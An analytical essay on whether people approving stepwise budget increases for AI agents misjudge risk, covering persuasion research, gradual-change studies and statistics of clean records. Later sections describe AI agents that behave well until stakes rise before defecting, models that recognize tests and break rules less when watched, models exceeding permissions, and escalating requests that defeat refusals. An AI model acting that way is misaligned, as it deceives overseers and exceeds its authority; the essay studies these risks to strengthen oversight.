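The people in these experiments were asked to give up something of their own, such as an afternoon or the view from their front window. A budget approver spends an organization's money, which makes it easier to say yes and suggests that approvers may agree readily even without a smaller request first. The foot-in-the-door technique would then add little. If an approver already grants 95 percent of requests for an extra 10 percent, a smaller earlier request cannot raise that rate by 16 points.

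An approver also has a duty to refuse some requests and is paid to make the decision, both of which could weaken self-perception. Someone who signs off on a budget because that is their job has no particular reason to conclude that they are a generous person. But the pressure for consistency may be stronger at work than on a doorstep, because earlier decisions are on record and colleagues can cite them. An approver who granted $1,100 last week has to explain why $1,210 is too much this week, and "it's more than we reviewed" was just as true of the $1,100. The meta-analyses can't show which effect is stronger. Weekly budget requests are always made in separate sessions, and Ferguson and colleagues excluded experiments that separated the two requests in this way, as well as all decisions by organizations.

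A bigger difference between the experiments and the worked case is the number of requests. Freedman and Fraser made only two, the second vastly larger than the first, whereas each request in the worked case is only 10 percent above the last cap. The budget can keep climbing if the approver just stays as compliant as before. The foot-in-the-door effect would matter more if the agents asked to triple their cap after a few modest raises. The experiments give some reason to expect that an approver would be more receptive then than at the start, but no reason to assume that ten small approvals have ten times the influence of one. The influence might build up or level off, or the approver might get annoyed.

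Annoyance is most plausible when an agent asks twice within minutes, as a coding agent with a low session limit easily could. If the logic of Chartrand and colleagues' experiment applies, people might resist the second prompt more than the first. A weekly request leaves enough time for any irritation to fade. But nobody knows whether people resent persistence from a program as they do from a person, or whether they click to make the prompt go away.

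A request in the middle of a task resembles another sales technique more closely. In the low-ball procedure, someone agrees to a deal and then learns that it costs more. Burger and Caputo (2015) give the example of a car dealer who settles on a price and then "discovers" that the car actually costs $500 more. When this works, more buyers accept the higher price than if the dealer had named it at the outset. Burger and Caputo note that it does not work in every study. An approver faced with something like Avilla's unfinished ten-cent session has already accepted the task and would get nothing for the money spent so far unless they pay more. No one has to be devious for this to happen. An agent or its user only has to underestimate the cost at the start. (Escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action, is a separate idea, and it doesn't describe the worked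 case, where the agents appear to be succeeding.)

### Asking for too much first

An agent could also get a larger budget by first making an unreasonably large request. In the door-in-the-face effect, people who have refused a large request become more likely to grant a smaller one. Robert Cialdini and colleagues demonstrated this in 1975 with 72 students at Arizona State University. They asked some of the students to commit to two years of regular volunteering at a juvenile detention center. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with 16.7 percent of students who were asked only about the zoo trip.

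Cialdini's explanation was reciprocity. The requester seems to have made a concession by asking for less, and the other person feels obliged to make one in return. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), controls in the original experiment showed that people had to refuse the large request themselves and that the same requester had to follow it with the smaller one. Hearing about a much bigger favor was not enough, so it is unlikely that the zoo trip just looked small by contrast.

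The experiment has held up better than the soap survey. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated it with 410 people at the University of Cologne about 45 years later, using the same requests. In his article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, Genschow reports that the results followed almost exactly the same pattern and that further analyses supported reciprocity as an explanation.

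Across all studies, the effect is again smaller than in the famous study. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found a correlation of .14 for whether people said yes, pooled from 89 comparisons, and .08 for whether they then did what they had agreed to, pooled from 53. With agreement rates near one half, these are gaps of about 14 and 8 percentage points. An earlier review by Feeley and colleagues, *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), found .126 for saying yes and a statistically insignificant .052 for following through.

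The higher figure is probably the relevant one for a budget approver. A student can promise to go to the zoo and not turn up, but pressing "Approve" is itself what the requester wanted. The 50-year review also found that the technique had more effect on what people actually did when the request was for money than when it was for volunteering. That is mildly worrying for budgets, though the money in such experiments is usually a donation from the person's own pocket. The technique had more effect on whether people said yes when few would have agreed to the smaller request anyway, so again there is little room for it to influence an approver who already grants most requests.

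Suppose the agents in the worked case ask for $10,000 a week, the approver refuses, and the agents settle for $2,000. That one decision doubles the cap, which would take eight weekly raises of 10 percent, yet the approver may feel they drove a hard bargain. So a firm refusal is not evidence that the limit is safe. Anyone reviewing the records should compare what the approver granted next with the baseline, not with the refused request.

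The approval process determines whether such bargaining can take place. Anthropic's requests contain no amount, so an agent or employee could name an inflated figure only in a separate message. At OpenAI, the written justification could contain one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* cites research in which negotiators who spotted this tactic trusted the other side less. Approvers would soon notice it if an agent asked for ten times its cap every week.

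Whether people feel they owe a concession to software is an open question. Earlier studies found that door-in-the-face works through computers as well as face to face, but people can believe there is a person at the other end. A brief search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI system made either sequence of requests to people. Researchers have studied the reverse case, in which people make the requests to an AI model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that escalating from innocent requests to harmful ones overcame the models' refusals in 84 to 94 percent of attempts on average. The requests were for forbidden content, not money, but the results are a reason for caution before letting a language model approve budget increases.

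## Do reviewers miss a change that comes slowly?

Because each raise in the worked case is small, the approver might not notice how far the cap has moved. The laboratory experiment closest to this situation seemed to show that people approve a bad figure far more often when it rises gradually than when it jumps, but one of the experiment's two authors no longer stands by it.

### The jar of pennies

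In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested whether auditors and other watchdogs overlook misconduct that develops gradually. In the first of their four studies, 76 people, most of them students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies. Each photograph came with an estimate of the money in the jar, which they could approve or reject. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount.

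The jar always held about $10. Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14 in round 11. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in round 11. From round 11 to round 16, both groups saw identical estimates of about $14. Over those six rounds, the gradual group approved 52 percent of the estimates and the abrupt group 24 percent.

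Participants had a reason to approve figures they did not believe. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved and nothing for a rejection. The computer checked one estimate in ten and charged them $5 if they had approved it and it was off by more than 10 percent. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in penalties, for an expected profit of 6 cents. Approving a $12 estimate would have lost 2 cents on average, so the scheme slightly rewarded people for approving the worst figures. Gino and Bazerman intended it to resemble the position of an auditor who depends on a client's fees. A budget approver may be in a similar position if a refusal brings complaints about unfinished work and hardly anyone checks the approvals.

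The later studies changed the payments to see whether money explained the result.

| Study | People | How approvers earned money | Approved, gradual rise | Approved, sudden jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76 | Share of approved estimates, risk of a penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 74 | Same as Study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | Same as Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
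| 3, without incentives | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgment | 19% | 3% |

On these figures, people in both groups approved more when they stood to gain money, but the gap between the groups remained even when they didn't. Participants in Study 2 also estimated the contents of the jar after round 12. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23. The slow rise apparently raised people's estimates by about a dollar, but they still didn't think the jar held $14. Many of them must have approved figures that they thought were too high.

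In Study 3, the gradual group decided faster (5.6 seconds against 7.4) and completed fewer word fragments, such as "CH _ _ _", with words about cheating. Gino and Bazerman took this as evidence that people don't fully notice a slow change. A simpler explanation for the faster decisions may be that the gradual group had already spent several rounds thinking about inflated estimates.

The design has a flaw, because part of the gap between the groups may have come from how many inflated estimates people had seen, not from how slowly the estimates grew. By round 11, the gradual group had seen seven estimates that were more than 10 percent too high, and the abrupt group had seen none. In Study 1, the abrupt group's approval rate then rose from 3 percent in round 11 to 37 percent in round 16, although the estimates had stopped rising. It is also odd that the gradual group's approval rate jumped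 from 26 to 61 percent between rounds 11 and 12, when round 11 was just one more step of about 40 cents for this group. Gino and Bazerman suggest that people may become less sensitive to repeated violations, but that doesn't explain why the jump happened so suddenly at that point.

### The failed replication

In February 2025, Bazerman posted a statement about the paper on Many Co-Authors, a website where people who published with Francesca Gino document where their data came from. He wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of "a representative study" from the paper and that it did not confirm the original results. He had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them.

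The statement doesn't specify which of the four studies the team repeated, how many people took part or how often they approved the estimates, so it's unclear whether the effect disappeared or only shrank. Another replication is easy to confuse with this one because Bazerman took part in both. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025) retested a different paper, about whether a chance outcome changes people's judgment of how ethical a decision was. That replication also failed, but its numbers can't replace the missing ones.

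Bazerman, the paper's second author, also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the 2009 studies. Bazerman said he had neither the raw data nor what he would need to reproduce the published results.

The 2009 paper wasn't part of the misconduct case against Gino, and Harvard's findings don't establish anything about its data. A Harvard Business School investigation found in 2023 that she had committed research misconduct, according to a *Science* article quoted in the forum thread *Research fraud (plagiarism, data faking, etc)*. Three researchers who examine suspicious data had brought the case to Harvard. According to Data Colada's *Clusterfake*, their report covered four studies, the first in a 2012 paper on whether people are more honest when they sign a form at the top. The four papers in the case appeared between 2012 and 2020. Harvard dismissed Gino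 in May 2025, and she denies falsifying data.

The failed replication is reason enough not to rely on the jar experiment or use its figures of 52 and 24 percent to predict what a budget approver will do. But one failed replication of one study can't establish that people notice gradual changes as well as sudden ones.

### Cheating a little more each time

The next closest evidence concerns people's own misconduct. *The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four studies with several rounds each. Gino was not a co-author. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of the studies, in which 73 students solved math problems, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope of cash. Hidden codes let the researchers match the worksheets to the answer sheets and see who had cheated.

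All the students earned $2.50 per correct answer in the third and final round. One group had earned $2.50 from the start, another had earned nothing in the first two rounds, and a third group's pay had risen from 25 cents to $1.00 and then to $2.50. The students whose pay rose gradually cheated at twice the rate of the others. The comparison with the students who always earned $2.50 is more useful, because they'd had just as many paid chances to cheat. The design therefore avoids the main flaw in the jar experiment.

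Welsh and colleagues explain the result by moral disengagement, in which people find excuses that make a wrong act seem acceptable. A small theft is easy to excuse, and people can then use the same excuse for a larger one. In another of their experiments, asking people to think about risks and bad outcomes just before they could cheat prevented the cheating.

The experiment seems to have no published direct replication. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025), on repeated cheating, lists gradual change among the factors that may make moral disengagement easier, but cites only Welsh and colleagues for it. The experiment was small, with about 24 students per group. When researchers recently retested a large sample of social science papers from that period, only about half held up. It would be reasonable to treat this result as promising but not established.

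It also fits the worked case poorly, because the approver isn't stealing anything or breaking a rule. It would fit the requester better, since an employee who slightly exaggerates the agents' needs one week might find it easier to exaggerate more the next.

### The last figure on the page

Anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, has much stronger support. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The number was plainly irrelevant to the question, but the median estimate was 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65.

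In 2014, the Many Labs project retested four later anchoring questions, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York, with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four effects were replicated. But these experiments measured one-off guesses about facts that people didn't know. None tested a series in which each answer became the next anchor, as would have to happen for anchoring to drive a budget upwards.

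The forms that approvers use contain anchors, mainly the current limit and, at OpenAI, the recommended new one. A request for $2,200 looks modest next to a current limit of $2,000, but it is more than double the baseline of $1,000. An approver who never sees the baseline would judge the request by the current limit even without a psychological bias, because the form gives them nothing else to compare it with. Anchoring becomes the better explanation only if approvers who can see both numbers still go by the more recent one.

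The related status quo bias might work against the climb. *Revisiting the status quo bias*, by Xiao, Piara and colleagues, describes it as a general preference for sticking with an option chosen earlier, which should lead reviewers to leave the cap where it is. After 20 approvals in a row, though, approving may have become the status quo, and the bias could then favor another increase.

Budget approvers read printed figures, whereas people in the jar experiment had to judge an amount by eye. Psychologists have found that people often miss gradual changes in a picture, but an approver can easily read that a cap has gone from $2,000 to $2,200. The approver can still lose track of the total rise since the baseline and of what the agents can now do with the money.

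### When problems are rare

A long clean record may also make approvers worse at spotting the one request they should refuse. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested a version of this in 2005 with a task modeled on airport baggage screening. People searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and need more convincing before they say something is there.

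Other researchers have repeated this finding many times, including with professionals. In a 2013 study by Karla Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 12 percent of breast cancers in a set of images where half showed cancer. When the researchers slipped the same images into the clinic's normal work, where cancer is rare, the radiologists missed 30 percent. But when Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer in a 2007 study, the extra misses largely went away. Many participants had noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key. Corrections helped much less in later experiments with harder searches.

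This evidence applies to budgets only if the approver has something to search. A baggage screener can see a hammer in an X-ray, but a request that contains the current cap, the week's spending and one line of explanation may look the same whether or not the agents are about to cause trouble. An approver who reads the agents' logs each week and almost never finds anything wrong is in a much more similar position to the screener.

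### When people become stricter

One well-known result points the other way. David Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, blue dots became rarer as the series went on, and these people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral faces as threatening.

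In a third task, which resembled an approver's job, participants decided whether to let proposed scientific studies go ahead. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. In the dot task, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to be consistent.

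On this evidence, an approver who hasn't seen a bad request in months might become fussier rather than more careless. That seems to contradict the work on rare targets, and in 2021 Wenyi Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues looked for the reason. They repeated the dot task with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. Without feedback, people counted more shades as blue as blue dots became rare, replicating the 2018 result. With feedback, they became more reluctant to call a dot blue, as in the baggage task.

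A budget approver gets some feedback, but it is lopsided. After an approval, a quiet week makes the decision look right, even if the agents came close to doing damage. After a refusal, the approver hears about the unfinished work but never learns whether the larger budget would have caused harm. This is closer to the conditions in which people miss rare problems. Someone who reviews requests from many teams and never hears the results is closer to Levari's participants, and might well become stricter as bad requests become less common.

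Concept change also requires the requests to differ from one another. Levari's participants saw a range of colors, faces and proposals, while the approver in the worked case sees the same 10 percent request every week. If the approver pays attention to dollar amounts rather than percentages, the experiment supports the opposite prediction, because the amounts keep growing. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people's idea of blue narrowed. By the same logic, an approver who sees more and more large requests might stop thinking of them as large.

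### The missing experiment

To test budget approvals directly, an experiment would have to recreate the whole series of requests. It would need at least four groups, all of whom finish by deciding on a cap of, say, $2,200:

- The first group approves or refuses weekly raises of about 10 percent from a baseline of $1,000.
- The second group handles the same number of requests, but all of them are to renew the $1,000 cap until the last one asks for $2,200.
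- The third group takes over from another approver when the cap is already $2,000, and sees only the final request.
- The fourth group also takes over at $2,000, but the request shows the baseline and every earlier raise.

Comparing the first two groups would test whether a gradual rise matters when people have handled the same number of requests. The researchers would have to count people in the first group who refuse a raise and so leave the planned path, because otherwise only the most lenient approvers would remain. If newcomers in the third group approve as readily as the first group, anchoring on the current figure is probably the cause. If they approve less often, people in the first group may be defending their own earlier decisions. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Barry Staw's 1976 work on this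 kind of personal responsibility, which is a reason to separate its effect from anchoring. The fourth group would show whether the history changes anyone's mind.

The researchers would also have to decide which requests deserve approval. In the jar experiment, a $14 estimate was always wrong, but a larger budget is sometimes a good idea. The simulated agents should therefore do useful work that is sometimes worth the extra money, and the risk of damage should rise with the cap at a known rate. The researchers could then count both harmful approvals and wasteful refusals. If they counted only harmful approvals, a group that refused every request would get the best score.

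In this setup, the researchers could vary how often a dangerous request appears, whether approvers earn more for approving requests or for judging them correctly, and what feedback they get afterwards (none, a report that the week passed without incident, or a log that includes near misses). They could also vary whether a person or an AI agent makes the request, and whether requests arrive minutes or days apart. At the end, they should ask each participant what the original cap was and how much damage the agents could now do. The answers would distinguish people who hadn't noticed the growth from people who noticed and approved anyway.

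Such an experiment would need more people than the older ones had. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two approval rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people if each person's final decision counts once. A gap as large as 52 against 24 percent would take about 43 people per group. A gap of 50 against 40 percent, which would still matter to a company, would take about 385, or some 1,540 people across the four groups.

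A large company could run a smaller version on real requests. It could randomly choose which approvers see the baseline, keep the rest of the form the same, and compare the two groups' caps six months later.

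## What does a harmless record prove about the next increase?

An approver who knows exactly how far the cap has risen may still approve the next raise because the agents have done no harm so far. Fairly simple statistics show how strong this evidence is.

### Trust that grows with experience

Many people who work on AI agents recommend giving them more autonomy as they prove reliable, much as lenders often start new customers on small loans and employers start new staff on probation. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities. Its companion report on managing agents recommends "graduated autonomy", in which organizations relax their approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Such a scheme can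 also reduce autonomy, as in one of the report's examples, from Amazon Web Services, where an agent automatically loses some autonomy after a security event.

There is a strong case for raising the cap in steps, because it lets a company discover common faults while little money is at risk. If the company in the worked case had started its agents at $6,000 a week, six times as much money would have been at risk when any fault first appeared. If it never raised the cap, the agents could do no more work than in their first week, however good they turned out to be.

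Economists have formalized the argument. *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are each unsure whether the other is trustworthy. They jointly set the stakes, starting low and raising them as they learn about each other, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) examines the most efficient courses the partnership could take when both partners act in their own interest. In these, untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly, and two trustworthy ones can end up cooperating however pessimistic they were at the start.

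This works only if a bad partner prefers to betray early. Suppose, in a much simpler version, that a partner can cheat once for a gain proportional to the current stakes, after which the relationship ends. The stakes grow by a fraction g each week, and the partner values a gain next week at δ times the same gain today. Waiting another week pays whenever

δ(1 + g) > 1.

With weekly raises of 10 percent, a cheat will wait if its δ is above about 0.91, meaning that it values next week's money at more than about 91 percent of today's. Only a very impatient cheat would fall below that threshold, so raises this fast would expose few cheats. Raises of 1 percent a week would move the threshold to 0.99 and expose many more. Watson's partners choose their stakes with these incentives in mind, but nobody in the worked case chose 10 percent to expose cheats.

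Most faulty agents are probably not scheming. An agent that misreads instructions or gets stuck in loops will do so whatever the stakes, so a low budget cap is a good way to catch it. The approver then has to decide how many clean weeks to require before raising the cap.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the agents cause harm in any one week. If p stays the same and the weeks are independent, the chance of n clean weeks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 percent:

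(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of harm after n trials without harm is about 3 divided by n. For 20 weeks without harm, the rule gives 15 percent and the exact formula gives 14. If agents did cause harm in 14 percent of weeks, about one team of agents in twenty would still get through 20 weeks without incident. The same formula gives a bound of about 12 percent per flight for the 24 shuttle missions that NASA flew before the Challenger disaster.

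Further clean weeks lower the bound slowly. After a year it is 5.6 percent, and the company would need 299 clean weeks, or almost six years, to bring it down to 1 percent.

The 14 percent figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate. The true risk after 20 clean weeks may be far lower, and an approver may have other reasons to think so. Bayesian statistics can include those reasons in a prior, which describes what someone believed before seeing the record. An approver who starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely should put the chance of harm in the next week at 1 in 22, or 4.5 percent. Another approver, whose prior clusters near zero with an average of 1 percent, might end up at 0.8 percent. Both have seen the same 20 weeks, and nearly all of the difference comes from their priors.

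*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), on self-driving cars, warns that when a record contains few or no failures, the conclusions are very sensitive to the prior, and an assumption added for mathematical convenience can lead to "dangerously unsound reasoning". How far the 0.8 percent figure can be trusted therefore depends on the approver's reasons for starting at 1 percent.

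### A record from smaller budgets

The rule of three assumes p doesn't change, but in the worked case the cap changes every week. By week 20 it is $6,116, and the next request would raise it to $6,727. Only one of the 20 clean weeks was at the present cap. How much evidence the other 19 provide depends on how risk grows with the budget, which the approver doesn't know.

| What the approver assumes | Evidence that counts | Upper bound on the chance of harm next week |
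| --- | --- | --- |
| Next week will be like any week so far | 20 weeks | 14% |
| Risk is proportional to spending | $57,275 spent without harm | 30% |
| Next week will be like weeks with at least half the present cap | 8 weeks | 31% |
| Next week will be like weeks at the present cap | 1 week | 95% |

The last row follows directly from the formula. One clean week is compatible with almost any level of risk.

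If the cap keeps rising by 10 percent a week, waiting hardly improves the bounds in the two middle rows. If only weeks with a cap at least half the present one count, there are always exactly eight of them, so the bound stays at 31 percent after 20 weeks, 40 weeks or 100. If risk is proportional to spending, the bound falls a little as the record grows but never below 26 percent, because next week's budget is always at least a tenth of all the money the agents have spent so far. The approver will feel more confident with every clean week, but will have no more evidence about the next cap than a few months earlier. With raises of 2 percent a week instead, the bound could eventually fall to about 6 percent.

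Engineers who work on self-driving cars face a similar problem when they move a car to new roads or update its software. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much credit the old record deserves under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. In its example, an assessor wants to be confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 driving scenarios. The assessor starts out 80 percent confident, and 200 clean scenarios in the new setting raise that to 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9 percent. Clean scenarios in the new setting count for much more than old ones, and adding old ones beyond the first 1,000 has almost no effect.

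Even this calculation is optimistic for a budget increase. In the example, 9 percent of scenarios in the new setting are adverse, compared with 14 percent in the old one, so the calculation assumes 90 percent confidence. An agent with a larger budget can do more things at once, so an approver has less reason to think that next week will be no riskier than the last.

*CUBICS* (2026), also on self-driving cars, proposes another approach: estimating the chance of failure separately for each kind of situation. A company could similarly keep a separate record of its agents' performance for each range of caps. It would then see that most of its clean weeks came from the low ranges.

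### Two faulty agents

The rule of three treats harm as a matter of chance, but the approver may be more worried about a specific fault. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault after a clean record:

P(fault | clean) = P(fault) × P(clean | fault) / P(clean)

Suppose the company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its agents have a fault that causes a visible error in 10 percent of weeks. Agents without the fault never cause harm. The chance that faulty agents would get through 20 weeks without a visible error is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The probability of the fault therefore falls to

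0.05 × 0.12 / (0.05 × 0.12 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.6 percent.

In this case, the clean record lowers the approver's estimate of the chance that the agent is bad from 1 in 20 to less than 1 in 150.

Now suppose the fault appears only when the cap is above $50,000 a week. Below that, faulty agents behave exactly like good ones, so both have a 100 percent chance of a clean record. The probability of the fault therefore stays at 5 percent, whether the agent has had 20 clean weeks or 1,000.

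If the company initially gives each fault a 5 percent probability, the record lowers the overall chance of a fault from 10 percent to 5.9 percent. But it slightly raises the chance of the hidden fault, to 5.2 percent, because it nearly rules out the other one. Almost nine tenths of the remaining risk comes from the fault that the company has had no opportunity to see.

In the worked case, the raise after week 42 takes the cap past $50,000. By then the probability of the first fault has fallen below 0.1 percent. The approver's clean record is the longest it has been, but it provides no evidence about the other fault, which starts to matter once the cap passes $50,000.

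A threshold like this can arise without bad intent. A large enough team of agents might overload a shared database or start overwriting one another's work. But the threshold might also be deliberate. Joel Sobel's economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who relies on an adviser without knowing whether the adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy has good reason to be honest for a while, because this builds the credibility that makes a later lie effective. The enemy lies when there is enough to gain, and then loses all credibility. If the enemy has always been honest until then, their record is the same as a friend's, so the person relying on them can't use it to tell which they are.

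Sobel's enemy and Watson's untrustworthy partner both want to cheat, but they have different reasons to wait. For an approver, the practical difference is whether small stakes tempt the agent enough that it cheats and reveals itself. Weekly budget increases are a poor test of this, because any patient agent can expect a larger budget soon and so has a reason to wait.

### Models that recognize a test

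A model would have to detect when its behavior counts in order to behave like Sobel's enemy. We don't know whether any current model has such a plan, but the newest ones increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test in which a model faces a hard or impossible task and may be tempted to exceed its permissions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded its authorized target in 48 percent of cases when it ran without the released product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the same model, says that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Apollo, an organization that tested the model, said of its own results that the model recognized it was being tested so often that low rates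 of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether it is aligned, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI.

Anthropic has tried to measure how far a model's belief that it is being tested influences its choices. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity while it worked through simulated situations, and a judge scored the belief's influence on a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results, which come from the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The score was high in 43 percent of that model's transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about which way the belief pushed the model, or how hard, which matters because a model that recognizes a test but behaves as it would otherwise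 is not a problem.

One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can make it much less likely to break a rule. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a forbidden shortcut, and the model took it 34 percent of the time. When the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 percent to 53 percent. These results come from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

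Still, they show how badly a record can mislead. If the runs were independent, a model that takes the shortcut 7 percent of the time when it knows about the test would have nearly a one in four chance of completing 20 such runs without taking it. At a rate of 34 percent, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000. An approver who saw only the announced tests could easily conclude that the model was safe for work in which it would take the shortcut about a third of the time.

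The agents in the worked case are doing real work, so their record should be more informative than a test. But a capable model might treat a small budget and close supervision as a trial period. Nobody seems to have tested whether models behave differently with larger budgets, though the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

### Many copies and hidden harm

Running ten agents instead of one lengthens a company's record faster, but it usually provides less than ten times the evidence because the agents share a model, instructions and tools. If one agent would mishandle a certain kind of file, so would the other nine, and the company won't find the problem in the record if none of them has met such a file. Ten agents working for 20 weeks make 200 agent-weeks, for which the rule of three gives a bound of 1.5 percent per agent per week, but that calculation treats the agent-weeks as independent.

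Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this problem. If m members of a group resemble one another with a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.8 agents. The 200 agent-weeks shrink to about 36, and the bound rises to 8 percent. With a correlation of 1, the company is back to 20 weeks and 14 percent. The true correlation is hard to know in advance. It may also be higher for the worst harms than for everyday mistakes, because an attacker who finds hidden instructions that work on one copy can try them on all the others.

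*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor has any doubt about whether tests are independent, and takes a conservative view of that doubt, a long enough run without failures eventually reduces confidence in the software. Very reliable software would produce a perfect run, but so would tests that mostly repeat one another. A few scattered failures can help rule out repetitive tests, and in the same analysis they sometimes allow confidence to grow where a perfect record would not. An occasional small, well-understood error may therefore be more reassuring to an approver than months without any errors.

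A clean record can also mean that nobody noticed the harm. If the company would detect only half of all harmful weeks, the 14 percent bound applies only to detected harm, and the bound on actual harm is 28 percent. Poor detection weakens the Bayesian argument even more. If the fault causes an error in 10 percent of weeks and people notice only one error in ten, 20 clean weeks lower the probability of the fault from 5 percent to 4.1 percent. If people noticed every error, it would fall to 0.6 percent.

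Some harm takes time to appear. An agent that writes software may introduce a security flaw that nobody exploits for months. If such a flaw takes eight weeks to discover, then in week 20 only the first 12 weeks are known to be clean. The highest cap in those weeks was $2,853, so the approver has no confirmed clean week at even half the current cap.

AI companies have this problem with their own records. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It said recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

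There is also a selection effect. People usually stop raising a cap once something goes wrong, so almost everyone considering another raise has a clean record. If 100 companies each had a 10 percent chance of visible harm from their agents every week, about 12 would have a clean record after 20 weeks. The approvers at those 12 companies would see the same history as an approver whose agents were safe.

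### How people read a narrow escape

A record without harm often contains other evidence about risk. Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer database and fails only because someone happened to have locked it for maintenance. No harm follows, but the attempt should make a careful approver much more worried. Experiments on near misses, in which people escape harm largely by luck, suggest that many approvers would instead become less worried.

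In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project. Each participant read a version in which the manager's decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. An organization that judges managers this way gives one who was merely lucky the same credit as one who was careful.

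They then tested people's own decisions by having participants run a simulated Mars rover from day to day, with pay based on performance. The participants learned that a severe sandstorm was 95 percent likely and would have a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half also read that the rover had driven through storms before without damage. Three quarters of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13 percent of the others. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described the result in a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, *How to Avoid Catastrophe*.

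The first group may not have made a mistake. According to the paper's online companion, Dillon and Tinsley gave both groups the same failure data, and only the near-miss group got the extra paragraph. Someone who doubts the 40 percent figure should lower it after hearing that the rover has survived several storms. But if the figure is reliable, the earlier escapes were luck and shouldn't affect the decision. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether Bayesian updating explained the pattern and concluded that it didn't. People who knew about the near misses felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure was statistically less likely.

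An approver could make the same mistake even if the form listed every relevant number. Telling them the probability of harm might not help if the clean record makes that probability feel less dangerous.

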